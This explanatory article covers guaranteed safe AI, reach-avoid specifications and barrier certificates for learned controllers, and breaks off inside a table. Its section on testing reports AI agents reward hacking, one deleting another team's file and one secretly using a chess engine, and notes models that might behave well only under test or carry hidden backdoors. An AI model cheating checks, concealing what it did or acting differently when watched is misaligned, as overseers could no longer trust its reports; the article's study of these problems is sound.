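# Guaranteed safe AI: reach-avoid specifications and safety certificates for learned controllers

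## What does guaranteed safe AI promise?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a checked, quantitative guarantee about their effects. The guarantee may be a proof that a system never does some particular thing, or an upper bound on the probability that it does. Either kind holds relative to a mathematical description of the world the system acts in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper published in May 2024, introduced the name and brought several existing research agendas under one definition. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funded a programme to build such systems.

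Regulators already hold aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices to strict safety certification, and the authors want the same for AI systems that could do comparable damage. They offer bridges as a precedent. According to the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

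### A rod, a motor and a network

A simple example is a hinged rod that a motor at the hinge has to keep upright. The state of this system at any moment is two numbers, the rod's angle from the vertical and the speed at which it is turning. Fifty times a second, a controller (called a policy in machine learning papers) reads the state and picks a torque for the motor. Gravity and the torque then produce a new state for the next reading. The sequence of states in one run is called a trajectory.

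The controller and the rod act on each other in a closed loop, and safety is a property of that loop. Examining the controller alone is not enough, because a torque that is harmless while the rod stands still can topple it when it is already falling.

An engineer can write a controller for this rod by hand, from a page of mechanics. She can also train a neural network by trial and error until the rod stays up. The network is then a learned component, and she can't tell from reading its weights what torque it will apply in a state that never came up in training. It may succeed in every trial she runs and still drive the rod into the bench from a small set of states with unusual combinations of lean and speed. Such failures hardly matter for a rod, but they do for a car or a power grid. Guaranteed safe AI is an attempt to rule them out by something stronger than further trials.

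### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to the system's actions; for the rod, it consists of the equations of motion, with some allowance for friction and draughts. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. It might require that, from any start within five degrees of vertical, the rod has a probability of at least 0.999 of coming to within one degree without first tilting past thirty. A requirement to reach one set of states without first entering another is called a reach-avoid specification. The verifier then establishes whether the controller meets the specification relative to the world model, and its output is the guarantee.

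The definition sets conditions for each part. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, such as a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that provably converges. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification. If feasible, it should do this by overapproximation, which means that the model allows everything the real system could do and possibly more.

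In symbols, a policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and state. A specification ψ assigns each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier *V* computes or estimates that number, returning a range in which it should lie. A guaranteed safe AI system is a bundle ⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*⟩ for which *V*(π, *m*) falls within some permissible set. For the rod, ψ(π, *m*) is the probability of success, and the system would meet the requirement of 0.999 if *V* returned the range from 0.9993 to 1.

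The world model can represent uncertainty as a probability distribution or as a set of possibilities. If the engineer knows the statistics of the draughts in her workshop, she can use a distribution. If she knows only that the friction in the hinge lies between two values, she has no basis for a distribution, but she can include the whole range and require the specification to hold for every value in it. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat human behaviour the same way, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both readable and accurate. The world model would instead list a class of things people might do, and the verifier would have to check the specification against each. This makes verification more cautious, and if the class is too broad, no useful controller will pass.

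The definition does not restrict how the policy is produced. The policy can be a network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier establishes, using the world model, that it meets the specification.

### How strong each part has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts on a separate scale, by how much safety an approach would provide if it worked. The scales do not measure how likely the approach is to work.

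| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of a pool of human judges | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, with checks against human-made ones | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | Standard test suite |
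| 3 | Causal models after a full audit by human experts | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract physical law | Logic at the top level, neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for bad inputs, from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, each with a human audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
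| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Complete encoding of everything humans might want | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a bound on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

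World models of level 4 or 5 exist where engineers can model the environment by hand, as they have for some aircraft and car controllers. For an economy or an ecosystem, the authors expect that machines will have to learn or write the model, which puts it at level 2 or 3 unless it passes further checks. One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its own sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

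The rod's specification sits at level 3, and control engineers routinely write specifications like it. Concepts like "harm" are harder to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, so a formal requirement that it never give harmful advice needs a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then someone has to read beliefs out of a neural network reliably. A measurable proxy for harm may track actual harm well in ordinary use, but it can stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. The specification therefore has to be more exact the better the system is at planning.

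Dalrymple and colleagues set level 8 as the minimum for verifiers. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would eventually cover every possible input, but someone has to stop it at some point, and they can't tell how much is left to cover. At level 8, a formula gives that amount. At level 9, the verifier is sound, meaning the true probability of failure in the model is never above the number it returns.

Level 10 requires a proof that humans can follow. The authors add that level 9 is enough where there is a formal proof, because a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. The whole approach relies on this difference. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 is enough to show that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding those factors by trying the primes in order takes twenty-three attempts, and for a number of several hundred digits the search may never finish, while the multiplication stays easy.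 The pair of factors is a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence proves a property and which is easier to check than to find.

A certificate can be checked without trusting whatever found it, so a developer can leave the search to a powerful, untrusted AI system and rely only on the checking program, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. In an arrangement called a gatekeeper, an AI system's output takes effect only after a proof about it passes such a check. In 2024, proponents described formal proofs as a very heavy burden even for simple software because they took so much specialist labour, and proposed shifting that labour to AI systems that interact only with a theorem checker.

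### Model and world

Three claims about the rod are easy to confuse. "No trajectory of the model tilts past thirty degrees" is a theorem about the model's equations. "In the model, a trajectory tilts past thirty degrees with probability at most 0.001" is also a theorem, but it allows for failures, and the figure depends on the randomness the engineer included in the model. "This rod, on this bench, will not fall over" is a claim about a physical object, and any proof of it must also assume that the model matches the bench.

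Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If a policy is proven to meet its specification over *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then one should assign a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> to the policy meeting the specification in reality. At fifty steps a second, with an ε of one in ten thousand, this bound falls to about 90% after twenty seconds, even with a flawless proof. Keeping it at 99.9% for an hour would require an ε of about one in 180 million. The formula shows that a proof gives little assurance unless the world model is very accurate, but it is crude, since a real error, such as the wrong mass for the rod, tends to be present at every step or at none.

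Some failures have causes that the model leaves out. Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips, which the proofs did not cover. Even a perfect theory of physics would not settle everything, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical law.

Some worry that the world is too complicated to model. The authors reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator or a rival can challenge them. They also want a runtime monitor, which watches the deployed system for signs that the model no longer fits, and a simple backup controller to take over when the monitor finds one. The backup is needed because switching the system off is not always an option,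 as in a moving car.

### What testing can establish

The alternative is to run the system many times and count the failures. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, so *n* runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If each run of balancing the rod lasts a minute, that is about three weeks of testing, and showing a rate below one in a million would take nearly six years.

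Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This slightly overstates what the test shows. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time, and at 95% confidence the test only excludes rates above three failures per million miles.

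Using a system's structure can reduce the amount of testing needed. If two sensors each miss an obstacle at most once in a thousand times, and their misses are independent, both miss it at most once in a million. Testing each sensor separately takes thousands of runs, while testing the pair directly would take millions. The combined estimate depends on the misses being independent, which may not hold in conditions such as fog that can blind both sensors.

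The arithmetic also depends on the test runs coming from the same conditions as deployment. For example, human drivers may grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the million miles of testing would then no longer reflect conditions on the road. The arithmetic further depends on the tester noticing every failure. If the tester catches only half of them, the number of clean runs needed doubles.

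Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by themselves), illustrates these points. The security company launched the tracker in December 2026 and keeps the test items for its 17 benchmarks private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. Gray Swan gives scores for 20 models, each the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. At the high end, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

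These scores help someone choose between an agent at 0.8% and one at 62.8%, and no proof about any of these models could replace them today. But 0.8% is still eighty times the 1-in-10,000 rate above, and the uncertainty is wide. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of runs. More runs of the same 25 researcher-written scenarios would not show how an agent handles users' future requests, which may be different. The score also counts all cheating runs equally, so a petty shortcut weighs as much as a destructive one.

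*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how much the wording of a test can change how often a model appears to cheat. Hoang repeated a test in which an OpenAI Astra model was told that its own chess ability was being tested, but had access to a chess engine. The model used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what you can work out for yourself, and the model did not use the engine in any of five further runs. Five runs are very few, and the results are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, but the fall from 20 out of 20 is too large to attribute to chance. Hoang concludes that the original wording left it open whether using the engine was cheating at all. That makes it a specification problem, which testers face as much as provers do.

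Noticing failures is hard too. Testers usually rely on people or other language models to spot reward hacking, but Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. He instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when they are used. This makes it possible to reliably count uses of the planted loopholes, but not of others.

### Whether testing could ever be enough

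Dalrymple and colleagues think testing could not provide enough assurance for the most capable systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone without the trigger. Deployed systems also face adversaries who search for inputs that cause failures instead of sampling at random, and who may be better at finding them than the testers were.

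Their deeper argument is against assuming that tests resemble deployment. A system that could tell the two apart might behave well only under test, and clean runs would then be evidence only of that ability. Powerful AI would also change the world it operates in, so new situations are to be expected. They therefore expect strong assurance to need an explicit world model from about the point where a system substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of autonomy. This is their judgement of where the evidence points, and they have not proved it.

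Other researchers dispute the case for guaranteed safe AI. The obvious objection is that a proof also needs an assumption about the world, and nobody knows how to write down the world model for a general-purpose agent. If so, proof and testing both rest on unproved assumptions, but the one behind testing has at least been checked against some real-world behavior. Proponents can answer that an explicit assumption is easier to criticize than a hidden one. That is true, but it helps only if someone can state the assumption for the systems that matter.

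Frontier AI companies have meanwhile backed a different remedy for weak testing, which is to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how evaluations can go wrong, including when models fake good behaviour. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which the developer states its safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This resembles checking a system against a specification with a verifier, but it relies on expert judgement instead of proof.

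A certificate would change whom the public has to trust. Anthropic gives evaluators access because it cannot publish everything they need to see, so outsiders must take the evaluators' word. With a certificate, parties who distrust each other could check the same claim for themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the verification that made some nuclear treaties possible. They also expect the approach to save work, because thorough testing has to start again with each new model, while specifications and verification tools would carry over.

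They want quick evaluations to continue alongside the more laborious work on proofs, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive. They name modest targets that could be useful early, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also concede that there may be another way to get a guarantee, which is to extract a readable policy from the network and prove things about it directly, without a separate world model. They suspect this is harder, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any policy that plays chess well. They say that which approach is easier in a given domain is an empirical question.

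## What does a reach-avoid specification require?

Like the specification for the rod, every reach-avoid specification has four parts: a starting set of states where the system may begin, a target set it has to reach, an unsafe set it must not enter before reaching the target, and a threshold *p*, the minimum probability of success.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define the requirement for systems that move in discrete steps. If the state at step *t* is *x*<sub>t</sub>, the controller π chooses the action π(*x*<sub>t</sub>), and the next state is *x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, π(*x*<sub>t</sub>), ω<sub>t</sub>). Here *f* describes how the environment responds, and ω<sub>t</sub> is a random disturbance with a known distribution, such as a draught. Let *S* be the starting set, *G* the target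 set (the goal) and *U* the unsafe set, with no state in both *G* and *U*. The controller meets the specification if, for every starting state *x*<sub>0</sub> in *S*,

Pr[ there is a *t* with *x*<sub>t</sub> ∈ *G* and *x*<sub>s</sub> ∉ *U* for all *s* ≤ *t* ] ≥ *p*.

A reach-avoid specification requires that, from every starting state, the system has probability at least *p* of reaching the target set without having entered the unsafe set by then. A high average over starting states is not enough. If a controller always fails from 4% of the starting states and always succeeds from the rest, its average success probability is 0.96, but it does not meet a threshold of 0.95, or any threshold above zero.

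### Four trips across a warehouse

One example is a robot that carries boxes from a loading bay to a packing bench. Its state is its position and speed. The starting set contains every position in the bay with the robot at rest. The target set contains every position within half a metre of the bench, at any speed, and the unsafe set contains every position on the staff walkway. The threshold is 0.95. The wheels sometimes slip, so two trips from the same spot can turn out differently.

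| Trip | Reaches the bench | Enters the walkway | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | At step 400 | Never | Yes |
| Short cut | At step 350 | At step 210 | No |
| Stall | Never | Never | No |
| Overrun | At step 400 | At step 430 | Yes |

A trip fails if the robot takes a short cut through the walkway, even if the box arrives, or if it circles between two shelves forever without endangering anyone. Together, these failures may make up at most 5% of trips from any starting spot in the bay. The specification treats them as equally bad, so an engineer who considers a collision worse than a late box has to add a separate, stricter bound on entering the walkway.

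The robot satisfies the reach-avoid specification once it reaches the bench safely at step 400, even if it rolls onto the walkway thirty steps later. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) warn users about this in *Fossil 2.0*, a paper on a software tool that searches for certificates. For cases where it matters, the tool offers a stricter requirement called reach-avoid-remain. The user names a final set that contains the target and shares no states with the unsafe set. A trajectory must reach the target safely and then stay in the final set forever. In a looser variant, the user names only the final set, and trajectories may enter and leave it as long as they eventually stay.

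Other papers call this kind of requirement reach-avoid-stay. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) proves that if a system with bounded disturbances meets this requirement, it must have an invariant set, which is a set of states it never leaves once inside. The bound matters because if the model allows wheel slips of any size, however rarely, a large enough one will sooner or later carry the robot away from the bench, so no controller can guarantee that it will stay there forever.

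Sometimes the engineer wants the specification to stop applying once the system reaches its target. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that might have to stay out of an intersection until it reaches a point where any conflicting traffic can see it. The intersection is an unsafe set only until then, and afterwards the car is supposed to drive through.

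### Why avoidance is not enough

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Either can be trivial to satisfy alone. A robot can avoid the walkway with probability 1 by never leaving the loading bay, or reach the bench sooner by ignoring the walkway. A reach-avoid specification combines the two requirements, so a robot that stands still fails it.

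An engineer can't solve the problems of reaching the target and staying safe separately and then combine the answers. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons. First, a controller may be able to do either one from a given state, but not both together. Suppose the robot's battery is low. It can stay safe by stopping, and it can reach the bench by cutting across the walkway, but it doesn't have enough charge to go the long way round. Second, a controller may be able to reach the target safely even if it can't stay safe forever. A robot with failed brakes on a slope may be bound to roll onto the walkway eventually, but it meets the reach-avoid condition if it passes the bench first.

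The liveness half also limits what testing can show. A test can catch a robot entering the walkway before it reaches the bench. But without a deadline, no finite test run can prove that a robot circling for an hour has failed, because it might still arrive in the next minute.

### Deadlines

A reach-avoid specification can have a finite horizon, where the system must reach the target within a fixed number of steps, or an infinite horizon, where there is no deadline. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) covers both cases with one definition and computes the probability of success by working backwards from the deadline. Let *V*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) be the probability of success from state *x* with *k* steps left. It is 1 if *x* is in the target set and 0 if *x* is in the unsafe set. In any other state, it is 0 when no steps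 are left, and otherwise it is the expected value of *V*<sub>k−1</sub> at the next state.

Suppose the robot is one step from the bench. At each step it arrives with probability 0.90, slides onto the walkway with probability 0.02 and stays where it is with probability 0.08. With one step left, its chance of success is 0.90. With two it is 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.972, and with three it is about 0.978, which equals the infinite-horizon value to three decimals. The robot therefore needs at least three steps to meet a threshold of 0.975. When a robot's position varies continuously, nobody can run this calculation state by state, so researchers look for certificates instead.

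A longer horizon can only help a system meet a reach-avoid specification, because the system has more time to reach its target, but it can only hurt if the specification requires avoidance alone. For example, if a patrolling robot has a 1-in-10,000 chance per minute of straying onto the walkway, it has a 99.4% chance of staying off it for an hour, a 36% chance for a week, and no chance of staying off it forever.

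According to *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024), a finite horizon is adequate for a system with a limited operating time, but an infinite one is essential when the mission's length is unpredictable. A deadline also lets us write pure avoidance as a reach-avoid problem. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) does this by defining the target as everything outside the unsafe set. It requires the system to be in the target at the deadline itself, so that being safe at the start does not count as reaching it.

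Žikelić and colleagues give guarantees over an infinite time horizon. Their method can be used with any probability threshold below 1, but the form of their certificate rules out a threshold of exactly 1 when there is an unsafe set.

### Guarantees in sequence

Real jobs involve several reach-avoid tasks in sequence. If the robot has to complete five in a row, each guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 0.95, then it completes all five with probability at least 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.77. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each target set lies inside the starting set of the next task. The next guarantee then applies wherever in the target set the robot ends up, because it holds from every state in its starting set.

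The warehouse specification violates this condition because its target set includes states where the robot reaches the bench at full speed. If the next task assumes that the robot starts from rest, its guarantee doesn't cover those states. The engineer has to add a speed limit to the target set, which makes the first task harder to certify.

Whether a threshold such as 0.99 is high enough also depends on how many times the system will run. If each of 100 independent runs succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the probability that all of them succeed is only guaranteed to be at least 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. To guarantee 100 successes with probability 0.95, each run needs a threshold of about 0.9995.

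*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for breaking a hard task into easier ones. The method uses a graph in which each node is a region of states and each arrow is a reach-avoid task from one region to another. An algorithm goes through the nodes in order. For each arrow, it searches for the highest success probability that it can train a neural controller to achieve and prove that the controller achieves. It multiplies these probabilities along each route, keeps the best product for each node, and does not continue from a node whose best product is below the overall threshold. When the system runs, it uses the controller for one arrow until it reaches the next region, then switches to the next controller.

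They tested their method on a simulated floor of nine rooms in a three-by-three square. An agent that moves at most 0.1 room-widths per step, plus random noise, had to get from the middle of the bottom-left room to the middle of the top-right one without touching certain walls. A single controller trained for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall, and their method gave no guarantee for it. They then split the trip into legs between room centres, with a limit of four hours for each leg. They obtained guarantees for nine legs, ranging from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best route had three legs, at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave a guarantee of 33.0% for the whole trip.

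A guarantee of one in three is too low to be useful for anything dangerous, but it is a lower bound. In the plotted sample trips, the three controllers never entered an unsafe area, so the true success rate is probably much higher. The result shows that splitting a task can produce a guarantee where the direct method produced none. Each extra leg lowers the guarantee, however, and another route with five verified legs has a guarantee of about 20%. The algorithm may also find no route at all. The simplest path, through the bottom-right room, failed because one of its legs failed verification.

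### From one target to temporal logic

The graphs of Žikelić and colleagues come from a small language for describing tasks, which *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) introduced. A typical task is to reach either the point (5, 10) or the point (10, 0), then reach (10, 10), avoiding an obstacle throughout. Every task in this language is built from reach-avoid tasks, combined in sequence or as alternatives.

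Linear temporal logic is a richer language that describes trajectories with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Reach-avoid is one of its simplest formulas. It requires the robot to stay off the walkway *until* it reaches the bench, and to reach the bench eventually. Temporal logic can also express requirements that never end, such as returning to the charging dock again and again or following every order with a delivery, which no finite chain of reach-avoid tasks can cover.

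The omega-regular properties are an even wider class. A property is omega-regular if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can read an endless trajectory and use the memory states that keep recurring to decide whether the property holds. The class includes "the robot is at the dock on every second step", which linear temporal logic can't express. It excludes "the robot has never made more deliveries than pickups" if the numbers can grow without limit, because the machine would need unlimited memory to keep count.

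Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, gave the first supermartingale certificates that bound the probability of any omega-regular property from above and below. Their theory deals with properties whose truth doesn't change when the first few steps of a trajectory are deleted. Reach-avoid is not such a property, since the deleted steps may be the ones on the walkway. The paper therefore joins the system to a finite-memory machine that records what has already happened. The combined state then includes whether the robot has been on the walkway, and the question becomes how the machine behaves in the long run. A separate question is whether a certificate always exists. *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) proves that one does for targets that a system reaches with probability 1.

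### Can a region of states capture harm?

All these languages build on basic facts about the state, such as whether the robot is on the walkway or the voltage is above its limit. They can express when these facts must be true or false, but someone has to define the facts separately. For harm to people, that means defining which states count as harm, and it isn't obvious that harm can be defined in terms of states at all.

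Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of the programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), offers an example of a specification for harm. Let ω stand for one way in which everything unknown about the world might turn out. The requirement is

Pr<sub>ω</sub>[ for some person *v*: *v* is harmed in World(AI controller, ω) and *v* is not harmed in World(do nothing, ω) ] < 10<sup>−4</sup>.

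The world model runs twice with the same ω, once with the AI system in control and once with the system doing nothing. Harm counts only if it occurs in the first run and not in the second, so an ankle that a worker would have twisted anyway does not count. The probability that the robot harms anyone who would otherwise have been unharmed must be below 1 in 10,000.

The formula compares the two outcomes person by person because a total can hide harm. Suppose a warehouse has ten injuries a year both before and after robots arrive, but the robots have prevented ten strained backs and crushed ten other people's feet. The total number of injuries is unchanged, but the formula would count the ten crushed feet as harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows that any definition of harm based only on what actually happens will fail to identify harmful actions in some situations.

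The formula is a pure avoidance requirement, so an AI system that does nothing satisfies it. The formula also ignores failures to help. If a robot carrying a defibrillator breaks down on the way and the patient dies, the formula counts no harm, because the patient would have died in the do-nothing run too. A useful specification would have to add a target, as reach-avoid does. The formula is also hard to check against reality, because one of the two runs it compares exists only in the world model.

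The main objection is that the formula does not define "harmed", and sceptics hold that nobody can write down what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Dalrymple acknowledges this claim in the thesis and makes refuting it a goal of the programme, using a tool that could let experts on, say, power grids or epidemics write models and specifications without being mathematicians. The programme had not yet achieved this in 2024.

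Learning the definition from human judgements has two problems, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences equally well, however much of it one collects, and the learned definition is usually another network that people cannot read. Measurable proxies tend to fail once a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the robot must keep a metre away from every staff badge, a controller trained for speed may cut through the aisle where a visitor is walking without one. A proof that the robot keeps away from badges would not protect that visitor.

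Specifications with a threshold have some advantage here. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to optimize further once it has done so. A reward without an upper limit always leaves pressure to optimize further. But the pressure also remains if the same controller is trained to be fast, since the fastest permitted route usually runs along the edge of the unsafe set.

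Nora Ammann, who co-authored the 2024 position paper and was the ARIA programme's director by the time of its second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, has answered that the sceptics demand too much. In her view, nobody needs to specify human preferences as a whole. It is enough to mark which parts of the state space the system must not enter in one application, and to err on the side of marking too much. A separate specification defines what the system should achieve, and the two together form a reach-avoid problem. She adds that people can inspect explicit specifications, and that AI systems can help find gaps in them by working out surprising consequences.

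Her reply is convincing where harm occurs through quantities that engineers already measure and limit, such as the voltage and frequency of a power grid. Cars also lend it some support, since Dalrymple and colleagues note that one can formally specify safety for a whole vehicle even when no one can define correct object recognition for its camera software.

However, a forbidden region drawn cautiously enough to contain all the harm may also contain much of the benefit, as one of Ammann's own examples shows. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and forbidding the virus if one could. This rule avoids having to simulate a whole human body, but it would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

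Critics have also asked how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit its users' psychology. Ammann does not define a region of states that would capture this requirement. She thinks chatbots are a poor fit for the approach because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She recommends the approach for supply chains, electrical grids and other fields that science already describes well.

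## How can one function prove that a system never enters an unsafe state?

After marking the unsafe states, an engineer still has to show that the system stays out of them, which no finite number of test runs can do. If the system involves no randomness, she can instead look for a function of the state that satisfies a few inequalities, which together rule out every unsafe trajectory.

The idea comes from an older method for proving that a system settles down. Take the rod again, without draughts, and suppose that the controller's torque cancels gravity and acts like a damped spring. Let θ be the rod's angle from the vertical in degrees and ω its turning speed in degrees per second, and let its acceleration be −θ − ω. Now define V = θ² + ω², which is zero when the rod stands upright and still, and positive otherwise. Since θ changes at the rate ω, and ω at the rate −θ − ω, V changes at the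 rate

2θω + 2ω(−θ − ω) = −2ω².

This is never positive. V falls except when the rod pauses for an instant at the end of a swing, and the rod comes to rest upright. A function that decreases along every trajectory in this way is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

A Lyapunov function can also help prove safety. The states where V is at most some number form a level set. Because V can't rise, a trajectory that starts inside a level set never leaves it, so the level set is an invariant set. If the rod starts within five degrees of vertical, turning at no more than five degrees per second, V is at most 50. Beyond thirty degrees, V is above 900. The level set where V is at most 100 therefore contains every starting state and no unsafe one, so the rod never tilts past thirty degrees.

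Safety doesn't require a Lyapunov function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Control Barrier Functions*, that a Lyapunov function makes all its level sets invariant. A rod that starts at V = 10 can then never reach V = 20, even though that would be safe. And a robot that patrols a loop forever may be safe, but it has no Lyapunov function that falls towards a resting point, because it never settles.

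### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate needs only one level that trajectories can't cross. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, gave conditions for a system that moves according to dx/dt = f(x, w). Here x is the state and w is a disturbance that may vary in any way within a known range. A function B is a barrier certificate if

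1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x,
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x, and
3. ∇B(x) · f(x, w) ≤ 0 for every state x and every w in the range.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which B changes as the system passes through x.

Along any trajectory, B starts at or below zero by the first condition and never rises by the third, so it stays at or below zero. Every unsafe state has a positive B by the second condition, so the trajectory never reaches one.

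For the rod, V − 100 meets all three conditions. Checking them requires the equations of motion but not their solutions, so nobody has to simulate a trajectory. Other verification methods compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system could ever get to. For most nonlinear systems, they can only approximate this set.

The third condition is stricter than necessary, since B could safely rise and fall as long as it stays below zero. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore give a version that imposes the condition only where B = 0, but this version can approve an unsafe system. Suppose a point moves to the right, with dx/dt = 1, from −1 towards an unsafe state at 1, and take B = x³. B is negative at the start and positive at the unsafe state. Its rate of change is 3x², which is zero at the only place where B = 0. All the conditions hold, yet the point reaches the unsafe state. Ames and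 colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the gradient of the function to be nonzero on the boundary. x³ does not meet this requirement. With the requirement added, the result goes back to the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo in 1942, and others have rediscovered it several times since.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also cover systems that switch abruptly between modes, such as a walking robot whose foot hits the ground. Each mode needs its own function. If the old mode's function is at or below zero just before a switch, the new mode's function must be at or below zero just after it.

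### A braking car

A barrier certificate applies to an existing controller, while a control barrier function h helps to choose the actions. By convention, h has the opposite sign from a barrier certificate, so it is positive on the safe side.

Suppose a car is *d* metres from a stationary obstacle, moving at *v* metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The obvious choice is h = *d*, but it doesn't work. It is still positive one metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s, when no braking can help. Stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/10 metres, so a better choice is

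h = *d* − *v*²/10,

the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so h = 10.

If the car brakes at *b* m/s², h changes at the rate −*v* + *vb*/5, or *v*(*b*/5 − 1). An early definition of control barrier functions in effect required that h never fall. For a moving car that means full braking at any distance, even five kilometres from the obstacle. Ames and colleagues use a weaker condition, which allows h to fall, but more slowly as it nears zero:

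dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (More generally, any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can take the place of αh.) Under this condition h(*t*) is always at least h(0)e<sup>−α*t*</sup>, because the product h·e<sup>α*t*</sup> never falls. If h starts positive, it stays positive.

With α = 1, the car at 50 metres must satisfy 20(*b*/5 − 1) ≥ −10, so it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. When h reaches 0, the condition requires the full 5 m/s². The table gives the minimum braking at 20 m/s for three values of α.

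| Distance (m) | h (m) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
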